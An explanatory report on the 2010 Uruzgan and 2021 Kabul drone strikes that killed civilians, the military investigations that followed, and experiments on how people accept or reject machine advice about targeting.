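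The Kiowas hit the vehicles with missiles and rockets and stopped when their crews noticed brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women were present. Estimates of how far the vehicles were from the soldiers by then range from seven miles (about 11 kilometres), in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*, to 21 kilometres, in the sociologist Alexander Holder's *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations*. Even at the lowest estimate, the vehicles were about twice as far from Khod as when the AC-130 first found them. Holder writes that the passengers were not carrying weapons.

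The U.S. Forces Afghanistan release *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) put the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured. The Week reports that elders from the passengers' villages also counted 23 dead, including boys aged three and four, but it gives a lower American count of 15 or 16 men. Stars and Stripes reports that the American inquiry's 23 were all men, so the two totals of 23 do not cover the same people. The Afghan cabinet counted 27 dead, including four women and a child. The US Army made 23 payments for deaths, so 23 is the best-supported total, though not certain.

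### How the doubt disappeared

People made all of these mistakes. No software classified the passengers or picked out the vehicles, so the mistakes reflected confirmation bias rather than automation bias.

Once the crew believed it was watching fighters, it interpreted almost anything as fitting that belief. It took a visible rifle as evidence that the men were armed, but when it saw none, it assumed they were hiding rifles under their clothes. It interpreted driving towards Khod as an attack and driving away as a flanking move. An investigator asked the air controller what the people in the vehicles could have done to prevent the strike. The controller answered that they could have "travelled north", back the way they had come.

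The captain might not have acted on the crew's mistaken belief after hearing the screeners' objections, but the screeners sent them by text and the captain relied on radio. The screeners typed to the coordinator, who read the message aloud. The pilot then chose what to radio to the air controller, who repeated it to the captain. Each of them had to shorten what came in, so "too far away to be flanking" became a position and a heading. The captain could not see the chat room and had no way of knowing that anyone disagreed. The screeners, who could not hear the radio, assumed that their view had got through.

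Some of the apparent evidence was also repetition or coincidence. The air controller spoke of "tactical maneuvering" before the Predator arrived, when the AC-130's crew could see little more than warm spots in trucks. The Predator pilot then reported "tactical movement", which to the soldiers would have sounded like an independent observation. Nobody had shown that the intercepted voices came from the vehicles, but the captain was struck by how often a message seemed to match something the vehicles did. With many messages and many stops over several hours, some matches were bound to occur by chance.

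The request for helicopters passed through a different chain and became more urgent along the way. The captain had asked for them as a precaution, using "AirTIC", an informal special forces term for troops who might soon be in contact with the enemy. By the time the request reached the helicopter crews, it had become "TIC", which meant that soldiers were already in a fight. Shortly after take-off, a Kiowa crew member said over the radio that trucks with heavy weapons and 35 to 50 Taliban were closing in, although no one had identified a heavy weapon in the vehicles. One of the pilots believed that the team on the ground was about to be overrun.

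Just before the attack, it also became harder for the screeners to raise doubts. At 08:45 the sensor operator told the coordinator to remember "Killchain". Holder explains that crews typed this phrase into the chat room to stop unnecessary messages during a strike. It helps a crew concentrate, but the chat room was also the screeners' only way to reach the crew. One screener had opened a private chat to ask the coordinator whether the crew was sure, and the first vehicle exploded during that exchange.

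### What the Army inquiry found

Major General Timothy McHale led the Army's inquiry, which, according to Holder, named four causes: ineffective command posts, the Predator crew's actions, the captain's decision to attack, and ill-defined terminology. The Los Angeles Times reported that McHale called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and found that it had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the vehicles were not an attacking force. During the interviews, one of McHale's investigators listed 19 passages in the transcript where the crew seemed set on confirming a target, and 13 where it had altered the screeners' assessments to fit that aim.

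The command posts performed no better. The officer who ran the night shift at Kandahar had been in the job for three weeks and had little training. The three more senior officers were asleep during the most dangerous hours, and the night officer saw no reason to wake them. After the strike, the command posts took about 12 hours to report civilian casualties, although the Predator's video had shown women and children at the scene. Stars and Stripes reports that the news finally came from a surgeon treating the survivors.

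McHale credited the captain with patience but found that the captain did not understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. McHale concluded that the decision to attack was within the rules of engagement but violated the intent of a directive to limit air strikes, which General Stanley McChrystal, the top commander in Afghanistan, had issued seven months earlier.

McChrystal reprimanded four officers, including battalion and brigade leaders, and admonished two junior officers. A reprimand usually ends an officer's career. Nobody faced a court-martial. As an Army investigator, McHale could not recommend discipline for an Air Force crew, so he asked the Air Force to investigate. Brigadier General Robert Otto conducted that investigation and was less critical. He found that the crew's "faulty communications clouded the picture", but that it had shown no improper eagerness to fire.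 Otto argued that the pilot had only passed on positions and that the captain had made the judgement about flanking. This is accurate but incomplete, because the pilot had the screeners' contrary opinion and the captain did not.

### Crew, command posts or remote watching?

Most commentators have blamed the crew, understandably, since the transcript shows them hoping to find weapons, wishing the passengers would drown in a river, and looking forward to the attack. But the transcript covers everything the crew said and heard, and includes other people only when they spoke to the crew. Holder argues that this makes a handful of people in Nevada look like the centre of an operation that involved dozens. There is no comparable recording of the captain or the officers in Kandahar. The crew's squadron commander also had a point in telling investigators that the air controller was already "leaning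 extremely far forward" when the Predator arrived.

Still, the pilot could have radioed at 07:10 that the screeners disagreed, even if he believed the flanking theory. That would have taken one sentence, and the captain had already held fire for two hours because of the convoy's distance and the lack of weapons.

The case against the command posts is similar. Kandahar had maps, a lawyer and a safer plan, and the day-shift captain testified that the post would have stopped the strike if it had known. But Kandahar could not easily reach the captain at Khod, who probably kept the satellite radio off to save its batteries. An urgent message would have had to go by chat to the Predator crew and by radio to the air controller, so that the captain could switch on a satellite phone. More attention from above would not necessarily have helped, because Benton, the most senior officer to intervene,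 had the direction of travel wrong and wanted a strike.

Gregory accepts much of the criticism of both groups but traces the cause to how the US military spread surveillance across two continents. People in different places saw pictures of different quality, used different channels and brought different assumptions, so "nobody had a clear and full view". In Gregory's account, the pilot talked to the air controller for hours and, despite the distance, felt involved in the soldiers' danger and wanted to protect them, while the Afghans on the screen were silent.

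This explains the strength of the crew's loyalty better than callousness does. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the screeners were just as remote, had worse pictures and still came closer to the truth. Unlike the crew, they had no soldier talking to them and no missile to fire. This kind of error can also happen without a drone. In September 2009 a German commander in Kunduz declared that troops were in contact with the enemy, when the nearest troops were ten kilometres away, and overruled the reluctant pilots of two American jets. Their bombs killed at least 60 civilians.

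Gregory also cites a study by Larry Lewis, which found that drones firing their own weapons in Afghanistan in 2010–11 were ten times as likely as conventional strike aircraft to cause civilian casualties. But the two kinds of aircraft may have had different targets, and crewed helicopters carried out the Uruzgan strike. A closer parallel is a Predator strike in the Sangin valley in April 2011 that killed two American servicemen. There, too, analysts had typed crucial messages that the pilot and sensor operator did not see. Remote watching seems to better explain why the mistaken interpretation went unchallenged than why the crew adopted it.

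A fourth explanation concerns the rules. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, argues that the people involved decided early on that they wanted a strike and then worked to justify it. They needed weapons, men of fighting age and a tactical manoeuvre, so they searched for those and never seriously asked whether the travellers might be ordinary civilians. Holder does not accuse anyone of knowingly attacking civilians. The theory fits the air controller's language well, particularly a remark at 05:26 about trying to "work on justification". However, the same rules also delayed the strike by more than three hours, and when Cowan applied them to the same video, he concluded that they did not support a strike. The rules seem to have protected the passengers for as long as someone used them to test the case for a strike.

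### What changed

McChrystal ordered standard terminology, along with harder training scenarios and case studies for units preparing to deploy. He ordered a mobile team to teach command posts in Afghanistan how to identify and engage fighters. U.S. Forces Afghanistan said the units involved had to retrain on reporting civilian casualties. McHale also wanted to ban "military-age male", the label the crew and screeners had used for the men in the vehicles, because it had come to imply hostility. McChrystal agreed, but the journalist Nick Turse found the term still in use in 2013. Later Army guidance warned that words such as "flanking" can lead people to assume hostile intent where there is none.

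Better vocabulary might have helped at Uruzgan, where the phrase "tactical movement" was so damaging. But none of the measures McChrystal announced gave screeners a direct line to the air controller or required pilots to pass on the screeners' disagreement. The Air Force was responsible for drone crews' procedures, so McChrystal could only ask it to write some. In a statement that June, the US Air Force (2010) quoted its chief of staff as accepting that "mistakes were made". It promised to address the findings but did not say how.

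## Kabul, 2021: eight hours of surveillance and a mistaken strike

Eleven years after Uruzgan, Americans again watched a civilian vehicle by drone for hours and decided it belonged to an enemy about to attack. They believed the car, a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul, held a bomb meant for the city's airport. On 29 August 2021, a Reaper fired a Hellfire missile at it in the courtyard of a house, killing three men and seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an engineer for an American aid group, Nutrition and Education International, and was bringing water home from work.

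General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, described the day almost minute by minute in a briefing, and U.S. Central Command (2021) published the transcript. New York Times reporters reconstructed the same hours from interviews and the aid group's security camera footage. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted their investigation as *In U.S. drone strike, evidence suggests no ISIS bomb*.

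### Following the wrong Corolla

Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at an airport gate. The Americans were about to leave the country and had nobody outside the airport who could check suspicions on the ground. In the 36 hours before the strike, they received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks, several of which mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. The strongest lead was a compound that ISIS-K planners were supposedly using, and on the morning of the 29th as many as six Reapers watched it.

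A white Corolla stopped there at 08:52. From then on a strike cell in Qatar followed the car without knowing who was driving it.

| Time | What the cell saw | How the cell read it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:52 | A white Corolla stops at the suspected compound | The car and the place in the intelligence | The aid group's car, probably at the home of Ahmadi's boss |
| 08:52 | A man in the compound hands over a bag | Possible explosives | The boss's laptop |
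| From 09:05 | The car collects men and later drops them off | Suspicious stops | Colleagues travelling to and from work |
| 11:19 | Men unload bags and jugs at another compound | A match for a report about an ISIS-K leader delivering supplies | Staff at the aid group's own office |
| 14:00–15:47 | Men load heavy containers into the boot | Explosives | Water for Ahmadi's home, where deliveries had stopped |
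| 16:51 | A man approaches the car in a courtyard | A co-conspirator | Ahmadi's cousin Naser, a former US military contractor |

When he presented his review that November, Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, explained that the bag mattered because the airport bomber had carried a computer bag. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, he thought the intelligence was probably sound and the error was tying it to "that house and that car". The people involved made a mistake in sensor fusion by joining a report about one car to video of another.

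McKenzie had been more confident about the house. In September he still called it "very definitely associated with ISIS-K", because rockets had come from there the morning after the strike. The Times found that the rockets came from a launcher in the boot of a Toyota Corolla, close to the home of Ahmadi's boss, whose family said they had lived there for 40 years. The warning about a Corolla may therefore have been right. Said told reporters that the Americans never tracked the car they should have followed, according to The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike*.

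The report about supplies arrived at roughly the time the men were unloading the jugs, which must have seemed a striking match. But with so many reports and a car that kept stopping, some matches were likely to occur by chance, as with the intercepted messages at Uruzgan. US officials also told the Times that they had intercepted messages directing the car to make several stops. These could have been about a different car, or they could have been ordinary calls, such as the one in which the boss asked Ahmadi to fetch the laptop.

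### How much do several weak signs prove?

McKenzie said that during such a day "you begin to build probabilities", and that the "cumulative force" of the intelligence led to the strike. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, shows how much force the signs could have had. It can be written in terms of odds, here the number of bomb cars for each civilian car:

odds after a sign = odds before × (share of bomb cars with the sign ÷ share of civilian cars with the sign)

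A sign that is common among civilians therefore adds little evidence, even if nearly every bomber shows it. As an invented example, suppose that 1,010 white Corollas stop at suspected compounds over many operations, and ten of them carry bombs. Before any other observation, the chance that a given car has a bomb is about 1%. If the occupants of 80% of the bomb cars and 20% of the civilian cars pick up a bag, that leaves eight bomb cars and 200 civilian cars with bags. The chance that a car with a bag has a bomb is then 8 in 208, or just under 4%.

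Suppose the other two signs, heavy containers and several passengers, are each as common in each group as the first. Each sign then multiplies the odds by four. An analyst who treats the three as independent multiplies the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, from 10:1,000 to 640:1,000, and gets a probability of 39%. That is much higher than 1%, but the car is still more likely to be innocent than not.

Even 39% is too high if the signs tend to occur together. Someone who drives for an employer is likely to carry colleagues, their bags and supplies. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 civilian cars are work cars that show all three signs, and the other 800 show none. Each sign still appears in 20% of civilian cars, but 200 cars now have all three, instead of the eight expected if the signs were independent. If the same eight bomb cars show every sign, the probability is again 8 in 208, or about 4%, so seeing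 the containers and passengers as well as the bag doesn't raise it. Real signs usually overlap less than this, so the right answer would lie between 4% and 39%.

Confirmation bias can raise the figure much further. If the camera shows only containers but an analyst records "explosives", the calculation starts from a false input, a sign that almost no civilian car shows. With explosives in 80% of bomb cars and 0.1% of civilian cars, correct arithmetic then raises the probability from 1% to 89%.

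The result also depends on the starting probability. If the compound was just a family home, there was no more reason to suspect the car than any other white Corolla in Kabul. If one in 10,000 of those carried a bomb, three signs treated as independent would raise the probability to only 0.6%. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out that the Corolla is the most common vehicle in Afghanistan and that threat reports in Kabul often mention it.

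Two of the car's stops should have counted in the driver's favour. Around midday it spent more than an hour at what the Times identified as a police station held by the Taliban, who were enemies of ISIS-K. Ahmadi and his colleagues were there to ask permission to give food to refugees. The car also spent much of the day at the office of an American aid group, but Just Security notes that the strike cell apparently did not know whose office it was.

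### Two minutes to look for children

The cell watched the car for eight hours but had only about two minutes to check for civilians after Ahmadi backed into the courtyard at 16:51. The missile hit at 16:53. McKenzie said the cell fired then because the car was parked, which reduced the risk to bystanders, and because it was about three kilometres from the airport, the closest it had been all day. The cell had also set the missile to explode inside the car to reduce that risk. It reported one man in the car and one beside it.

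Ahmadi shared the house with his three brothers and their families. Relatives told the Times that several children ran out to greet him and sat in the car as he backed it in. The strike killed Ahmadi, his 20-year-old son Zamir and his cousin. The seven children killed were between 2 and 16 years old.

The video showed evidence of a child about two minutes before launch. The inspector general said this was "100% not obvious" and that "you have to be looking for it" (Lambert, 2021, *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*). He later told the Times that four adults and two children were visible nine seconds before launch, according to Just Security. Nobody in the cell noticed the children. Looking for civilians was part of the cell's job, though a small figure is easy to miss while concentrating on a car. Someone assigned only to look for civilians might have seen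 them.

The CIA was also watching. Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand reported in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10* that the agency warned of civilians, possibly including children in the car, after the launch and only seconds before impact. The sensor operator would have needed the warning almost at once to steer the missile away. It is unclear whether the military had told the agency that it was about to fire. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, even the strike cell's own support teams could add context only through a secure chat.

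The fireball was much larger than the cell expected from one Hellfire, and officials mistook this for proof that the car had held explosives. Experts who examined photographs for the Times saw no collapsed walls and only one dent in the gate, which suggested a single shock wave. Central Command's investigators eventually concluded that gas from a propane tank behind the car had probably ignited.

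### What the two investigations found

After his command investigated, McKenzie announced on 17 September that the strike had been a mistake. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then ordered the inspector general's review. The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan*, a short public summary, states that investigators interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. They concluded that those involved had genuinely believed the car was an imminent threat. They found no violation of law and blamed the deaths on execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), Said describes "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved".

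Officials disagreed about whether the cell had enough time. McKenzie told reporters that this was "not a rushed strike", but in the same briefing he spoke of "extreme time pressure". The short timeline had made careful analysis difficult, according to Said. Following a car for eight hours on one day cannot show what its driver normally does. A week of surveillance would probably have shown that he regularly drove the same colleagues to the same office. Without knowing that routine, the cell mainly saw more stops and cargo that it could fit to its theory as it kept watching.

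The Times later sued for the Central Command investigation and obtained 66 partly redacted pages. According to The Dallas Express, the pages show that analysts considered the car's route erratic and the men suspiciously careful when loading it. Both behaviors could have been innocent, since people also handle full water containers carefully and a driver dropping off colleagues seldom takes the direct route home.

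The pages also show that people involved in the strike soon suspected they had killed civilians. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that six of nine witnesses learned of possible civilian deaths almost immediately. One heard after about 20 minutes, and another learned after 25 minutes that civilians had been "masked in the courtyard". Within three hours, analysts had concluded that three children were dead.

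Yet a Central Command spokesman said that day that the command had "no indications" of civilian casualties but was assessing the possibility. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, called the attack a "righteous strike". Said attributed the false statements to haste and found no sign that officials had twisted information. He may be right about their intentions, but the released pages show that the analysts' doubts either did not reach the officials who spoke publicly or did not change what they said.

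### A person whose job is to disagree

The inspector general recommended placing someone in the strike cell to dispute the team's reading, a practice militaries call red-teaming. In remarks quoted by the Associated Press, he said this person would point out that activity the team found nefarious "could also be very benign". If an analyst reported that men were loading containers of explosives, for example, the dissenter could ask what the video showed, what else people in Kabul carry in such containers, and who owned the building.

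This remedy suits Kabul better than it would have suited Uruzgan, where the screeners objected but the captain never heard them. Said found that nobody involved in the Kabul strike had raised a concern, according to Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report*. Apart from the CIA's late warning, there was little disagreement for a better channel to pass on. A defence official told the Associated Press that better communication might have raised more doubts but might not have prevented the strike.

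It is unclear whether a dissenter would have prevented the strike. Said told reporters that his recommendations would "go a long way" towards preventing a repeat, but he based his public argument on how this strike went wrong, not on a trial of the dissenter's role. Uruzgan provides slight evidence that a dissenter can help, because a military lawyer seeing the video there for the first time advised against a strike, and his commander then looked for another way to stop the vehicles.

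However, colleagues may stop listening to a dissenter whose job is to object every time. The dissenter would also start from the same intelligence, and if it pointed to the wrong house, asking about water containers might not be enough. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies drone strikes, told The Intercept that reviews of earlier strikes had repeatedly made similar recommendations without addressing faulty intelligence.

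Militaries could test whether a dissenter helps by showing recordings of past operations, including some in which the threat was real, to teams with and without one. They would need to count both the wrong strikes the dissenter prevented and the correct strikes the dissenter delayed. Said intended his recommendations only for quick defensive strikes in cities, because other strikes usually allow days of surveillance. Just Security objects that many of the same methods for identifying targets and civilians are used in other strikes, so the errors are unlikely to be confined to emergencies.

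### An honest mistake, or negligence?

Nobody was punished for the strike. Austin left discipline to two senior commanders, one of them McKenzie, who had already accepted full responsibility for the strike. Hadley (2021) reported in *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says* that the two commanders made no recommendations on accountability. According to Kaufman and Liebermann, in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*, Steven Kwon, the president of Ahmadi's employer, summed up the official position as "there was a mistake but no one acted wrongly" and asked how that could be.

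The Pentagon responds that the threat was real and time was short. A bomber had just killed more than 180 people, and rockets hit the airport area the next day. Said acknowledged that he had weeks to study the video, while the strike cell had hours. On this view, investigators should judge the decision by what the cell knew at the time, and its conclusion was reasonable, though wrong.

A commander facing a possible car bomb might reasonably act before being sure. A 4% chance of a bomb would justify closing a gate, and McKenzie said the Americans had closed the airport gates. He also credited the Taliban's outer cordon with preventing some attacks. Neither measure made the airport safe, but both weaken the claim that only a missile could stop the car. The rules for this strike reportedly required "reasonable certainty" about the target and the absence of civilians. That standard is lower than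 the "near certainty" required for many other strikes, but it could hardly mean a probability below one half.

Critics also think the review gave too much weight to the cell's good faith. Human Rights Watch argues that the strike team did not take all feasible steps to protect civilians, and that the public evidence does not justify ruling out criminal recklessness or negligence. Just Security raises the possibility of negligent dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law. A person can sincerely believe that a courtyard is empty and still be negligent in checking it. The missed children are the best evidence of negligence, but two minutes of unclear video are not enough to prove it. If many people shared the fault, punishing one analyst would not answer the more important question of whether their commanders had given them a workable way to check.

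Outsiders cannot resolve this because the full review is secret. Just Security contrasts it with the partly redacted 120-page report that the Pentagon released in 2016 after an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz. Central Command released video of the Kabul strike in January 2022, according to The National Interest's *Pentagon Releases Video of Kabul Air Strike That Killed Ten Civilians*. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022) is also classified. It is a separate review of whether the strike followed the department's procedures.

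The government had promised to pay the family and to help 144 people leave Afghanistan, including relatives and the aid group's staff. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union told the Washington Examiner that by August 2022, 11 had reached the United States and 32 were still waiting to leave.

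## Two experiments on machine advice about whom to strike

The mistakes in Uruzgan and Kabul came from people misreading video. Software can now provide a second assessment of whether someone is a target, but this helps only if people can tell when to accept it. They may accept wrong advice (automation bias) or reject correct advice (algorithm aversion).

Air defence crews have killed people both by rejecting correct information from a machine and by relying on a faulty one. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on its own wrong judgement.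 In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces those accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automatic tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The units also routinely left the system on its automatic settings.

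Telling crews to trust the computer might have saved the airliner, but it would have made the Patriot accidents more likely. Neither case is a clear example of too little or too much trust in computers. The Vincennes crew may have disregarded the computer because they expected an attack, which would be confirmation bias, and the Patriot operators were partly following their organisation's habits. Experiments can separate these causes better because the researchers decide when the machine is wrong.

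### A robot that gave random advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had participants direct a simulated drone over 12 places. At each place, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. They answered and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and a robot then agreed or disagreed. Participants answered again, rated their confidence again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

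The robot said it could process such images but might make mistakes. It could not actually see them, and it disagreed with participants in half the trials, whether or not they were right. Participants never learned whether their answers were correct. Before the trials, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also told them that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so that never firing was not a safe choice.

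In the first experiment, 135 students took part in a laboratory with either a life-size humanoid robot or a projection of it. In the second, 423 American adults took part online and saw one of three robots on the screen.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
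| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

In the trials where the robot disagreed, people's final choices were right only about half the time. UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), reports this figure without limiting it to those trials. Over all trials in the first experiment, accuracy fell less, from 72% to about 63%, because people almost always kept their answers when the robot agreed.

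When the robot's advice matched people's own judgments, their confidence rose by about 16 points, even though the advice was random. A strike team that already believes a car holds a bomb, as one did in Kabul in 2021, could likewise become more confident after getting matching advice from a machine, without having learned anything.

People were more likely to defer to the machine when they were unsure. In the first experiment, those who reversed an answer had rated their confidence at 49 on average, compared with 66 for those who did not. Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round, which suggests that they took the killing seriously.

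### How many right answers did people give up?

The reversal rate mixes good changes of mind with bad ones. Holbrook and colleagues do not give separate rates, but simple algebra can estimate them. Take 1,000 trials in which the robot disagreed, and assume that first answers were as accurate there as elsewhere, which is reasonable because the robot disagreed at random. In the first experiment, 721 answers would start out right and 279 wrong. If people abandon R of the right answers and W of the wrong ones, then:

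R + W = 583 (all reversals)

721 − R + W = 538 (right answers at the end)

The second line gives R − W = 183, so R is 383 and W is 200. People abandoned about 53% of their right answers (383 of 721) and 72% of their wrong ones (200 of 279). They gave up wrong answers more readily, so they were not simply obeying. But they had started with more right answers, so the robot's advice led them to abandon nearly two right answers for every wrong one they corrected.

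The same calculation for the second experiment implies that people abandoned 70% of their right answers and 62% of their wrong ones, whereas the paper's statistical model found that they gave up wrong answers more readily. If they had abandoned both kinds equally often, accuracy would have fallen to about 45%, and if they had kept more of the right ones, it would have been higher, but the paper reports 41.3%. One of the percentages is probably wrong or measures something different, unless first answers were more than 75% accurate when the robot disagreed, ten points above the average. The reversal rate of 67.3% does not depend on this calculation, so the main finding stands.

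It is less clear whether the participants were foolish. Changing an answer makes sense if the robot is more accurate than you are, and people in the second experiment thought it was, rating its ability at 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.85. They had no evidence for this, but they also had little chance to find out whether they were right. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with an average student about four times in 12 trials, and the random one disagreed six times. The experiments show how far unsure people will trust an untested machine, but not that they would go on trusting one they had seen fail.

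### Cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues found much less deference. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The civilians came from a survey that Horowitz and Kahn had run in nine countries in 2022.

Each person had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds each. In the five harder rounds, one of the features was completely hidden. After the person answered, a short text usually gave the opinion of an AI system or a human analyst, and the person could keep or change the answer. The text described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. As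 in the robot experiments, the advice was right or wrong at random.

In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516) and civilians in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). The rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians in the same paper's statistical model, which adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

The difference comes mainly from which trials are counted, not from the adjustments. The lower percentages divide the errors by all the easy trials with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right and so could not mislead anyone. The model uses only trials with wrong advice. Halving the totals to 258 for cadets and 796 for civilians gives 7.8% and 18.0%, very close to the model's results. The higher figures are the better measure of how dangerous a wrong recommendation is.

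### The 45% figure for algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians'. They conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. These percentages are questionable because they may count people who already agreed with the machine.

The analysis appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, although the paper describes it as covering trials in which the AI contradicted that answer. Everyone had five easy rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice. That should produce about 524 trials with advice for 236 cadets and 1,560 for 702 civilians, close to the 516 and 1,592 reported. Random advice contradicts people half the time, so counting only contradictions would have given about half as many trials.

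If a cadet correctly answers "friendly" and the AI agrees, the cadet has no reason to change the answer. If the researchers coded every unchanged answer after correct advice as a rejection, they would have counted this cadet as averse to algorithms. The published counts fit that explanation. The AI gave correct advice in about 258 of the cadets' trials and 796 of the civilians', so the 229 and 718 recorded rejections would be 89% and 90% of those trials. Rates that high are hard to believe, especially for cadets, who had scored 77% in practice and would usually have agreed with correct advice.

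If the cadets did equally well in the easy rounds, about 199 of the 258 correct suggestions confirmed their first answers and about 59 contradicted them. The cadets would have rejected about 30 of those 59, or half. The civilians scored 52% in practice, and the same calculation suggests that they rejected about 304 of the 382 correct suggestions that contradicted their answers, or 80%.

These estimates are inferences from Kahn and colleagues' totals, and the paper does not report them. They are rough, because the practice rounds had no time limit and people may have done worse under pressure. But they suggest that the near-identical 45% figures are a poor measure of either group's reluctance to accept a correction, which may have been higher than 45% and quite different in the two groups.

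Both groups changed their answers slightly more often for the AI than for the human analyst, so that reluctance was not particularly about algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have kept their answers because they were confident in themselves rather than because they distrusted the system. The paper gives inconsistent overall switching rates, with 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians in its summary tables but 6.5% and 11.6% in the text. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their minds a little over half as often as civilians.

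### Why the two experiments disagree

The headline figures, 58.3% and 3.9%, measure different things, so it is fairer to compare how often people gave up a right answer when the machine contradicted it. The estimates for the aircraft task again depend on the assumption that people did as well in the easy rounds as in practice.

| Group | Task | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|
| Students, first robot experiment | Remember a symbol | About 53% |
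| Online adults, second robot experiment | Remember a symbol | About 70%, from figures that conflict |
| Young civilians, 2022 | Match an aircraft to a guide | About 35% |
| West Point cadets, 2025 | Match an aircraft to a guide | About 10% |

On this basis, the civilians in the aircraft task look more like the students than like the cadets. An important difference between the tasks is that the unmarked photograph in the robot experiments contained no clue to the answer, so a person with a shaky memory could rely only on the robot. In the easy aircraft rounds, people could work out the answer from the wings and tail alone.

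The robot talked, made faces and thanked people for changing their minds, but its manner explains little of the gap. In the second experiment, people reversed 67.9% of their answers when the humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. In the first experiment, the robot in the room had no more influence than its projection.

The differences between the participants probably matter more. The cadets were much better at the task. The civilians scored 52% in practice, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to want advice. The cadets also knew more about AI and could expect to use such systems at work. But after controlling for group, neither practice scores nor knowledge of AI predicted who followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but they did not test this. Fewer than half of the cadets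 they invited completed the survey, which earned a tiny amount of course credit, and those who did may have been unusually interested.

Another weakness is that the surveys were three years apart, and many more people had used AI chatbots by 2025. The civilians also came from nine countries, while the cadets were at one American academy. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft by its wings does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person is still a beginner with AI. This addresses concerns about the task better than concerns about trust in AI, which could have risen or fallen since 2022. Running the same test on American students now would help settle whether the differences in date and country affected the results.

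### Does knowing about AI help?

The full nine-country survey covered 9,000 adults. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to be more balanced. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index and measured how often people changed their answers after AI advice. The rate rose from 20% at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the top.

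The curve fits the prediction, but the survey counted switches towards both right and wrong advice. The peak therefore shows that people with a little knowledge were the easiest to persuade, not that they made the most errors. There is also little data at the high-knowledge end of the curve, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI completely correctly.

Skill at the task had a similar effect. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, while those with perfect scores did so 18% of the time. An adviser described as a well-trained human analyst was the most persuasive, but when the adviser was described as still in training, people preferred the AI. They may expect a half-trained person to make more mistakes than a half-trained machine.

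### Tests with soldiers and trainee officers

The largest experiment with military personnel comes from Israel. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and tested 2,015 people on it. The abstract of their paper, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy civilian harm (reprinted in Schneier, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. More detailed information closed the gap. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

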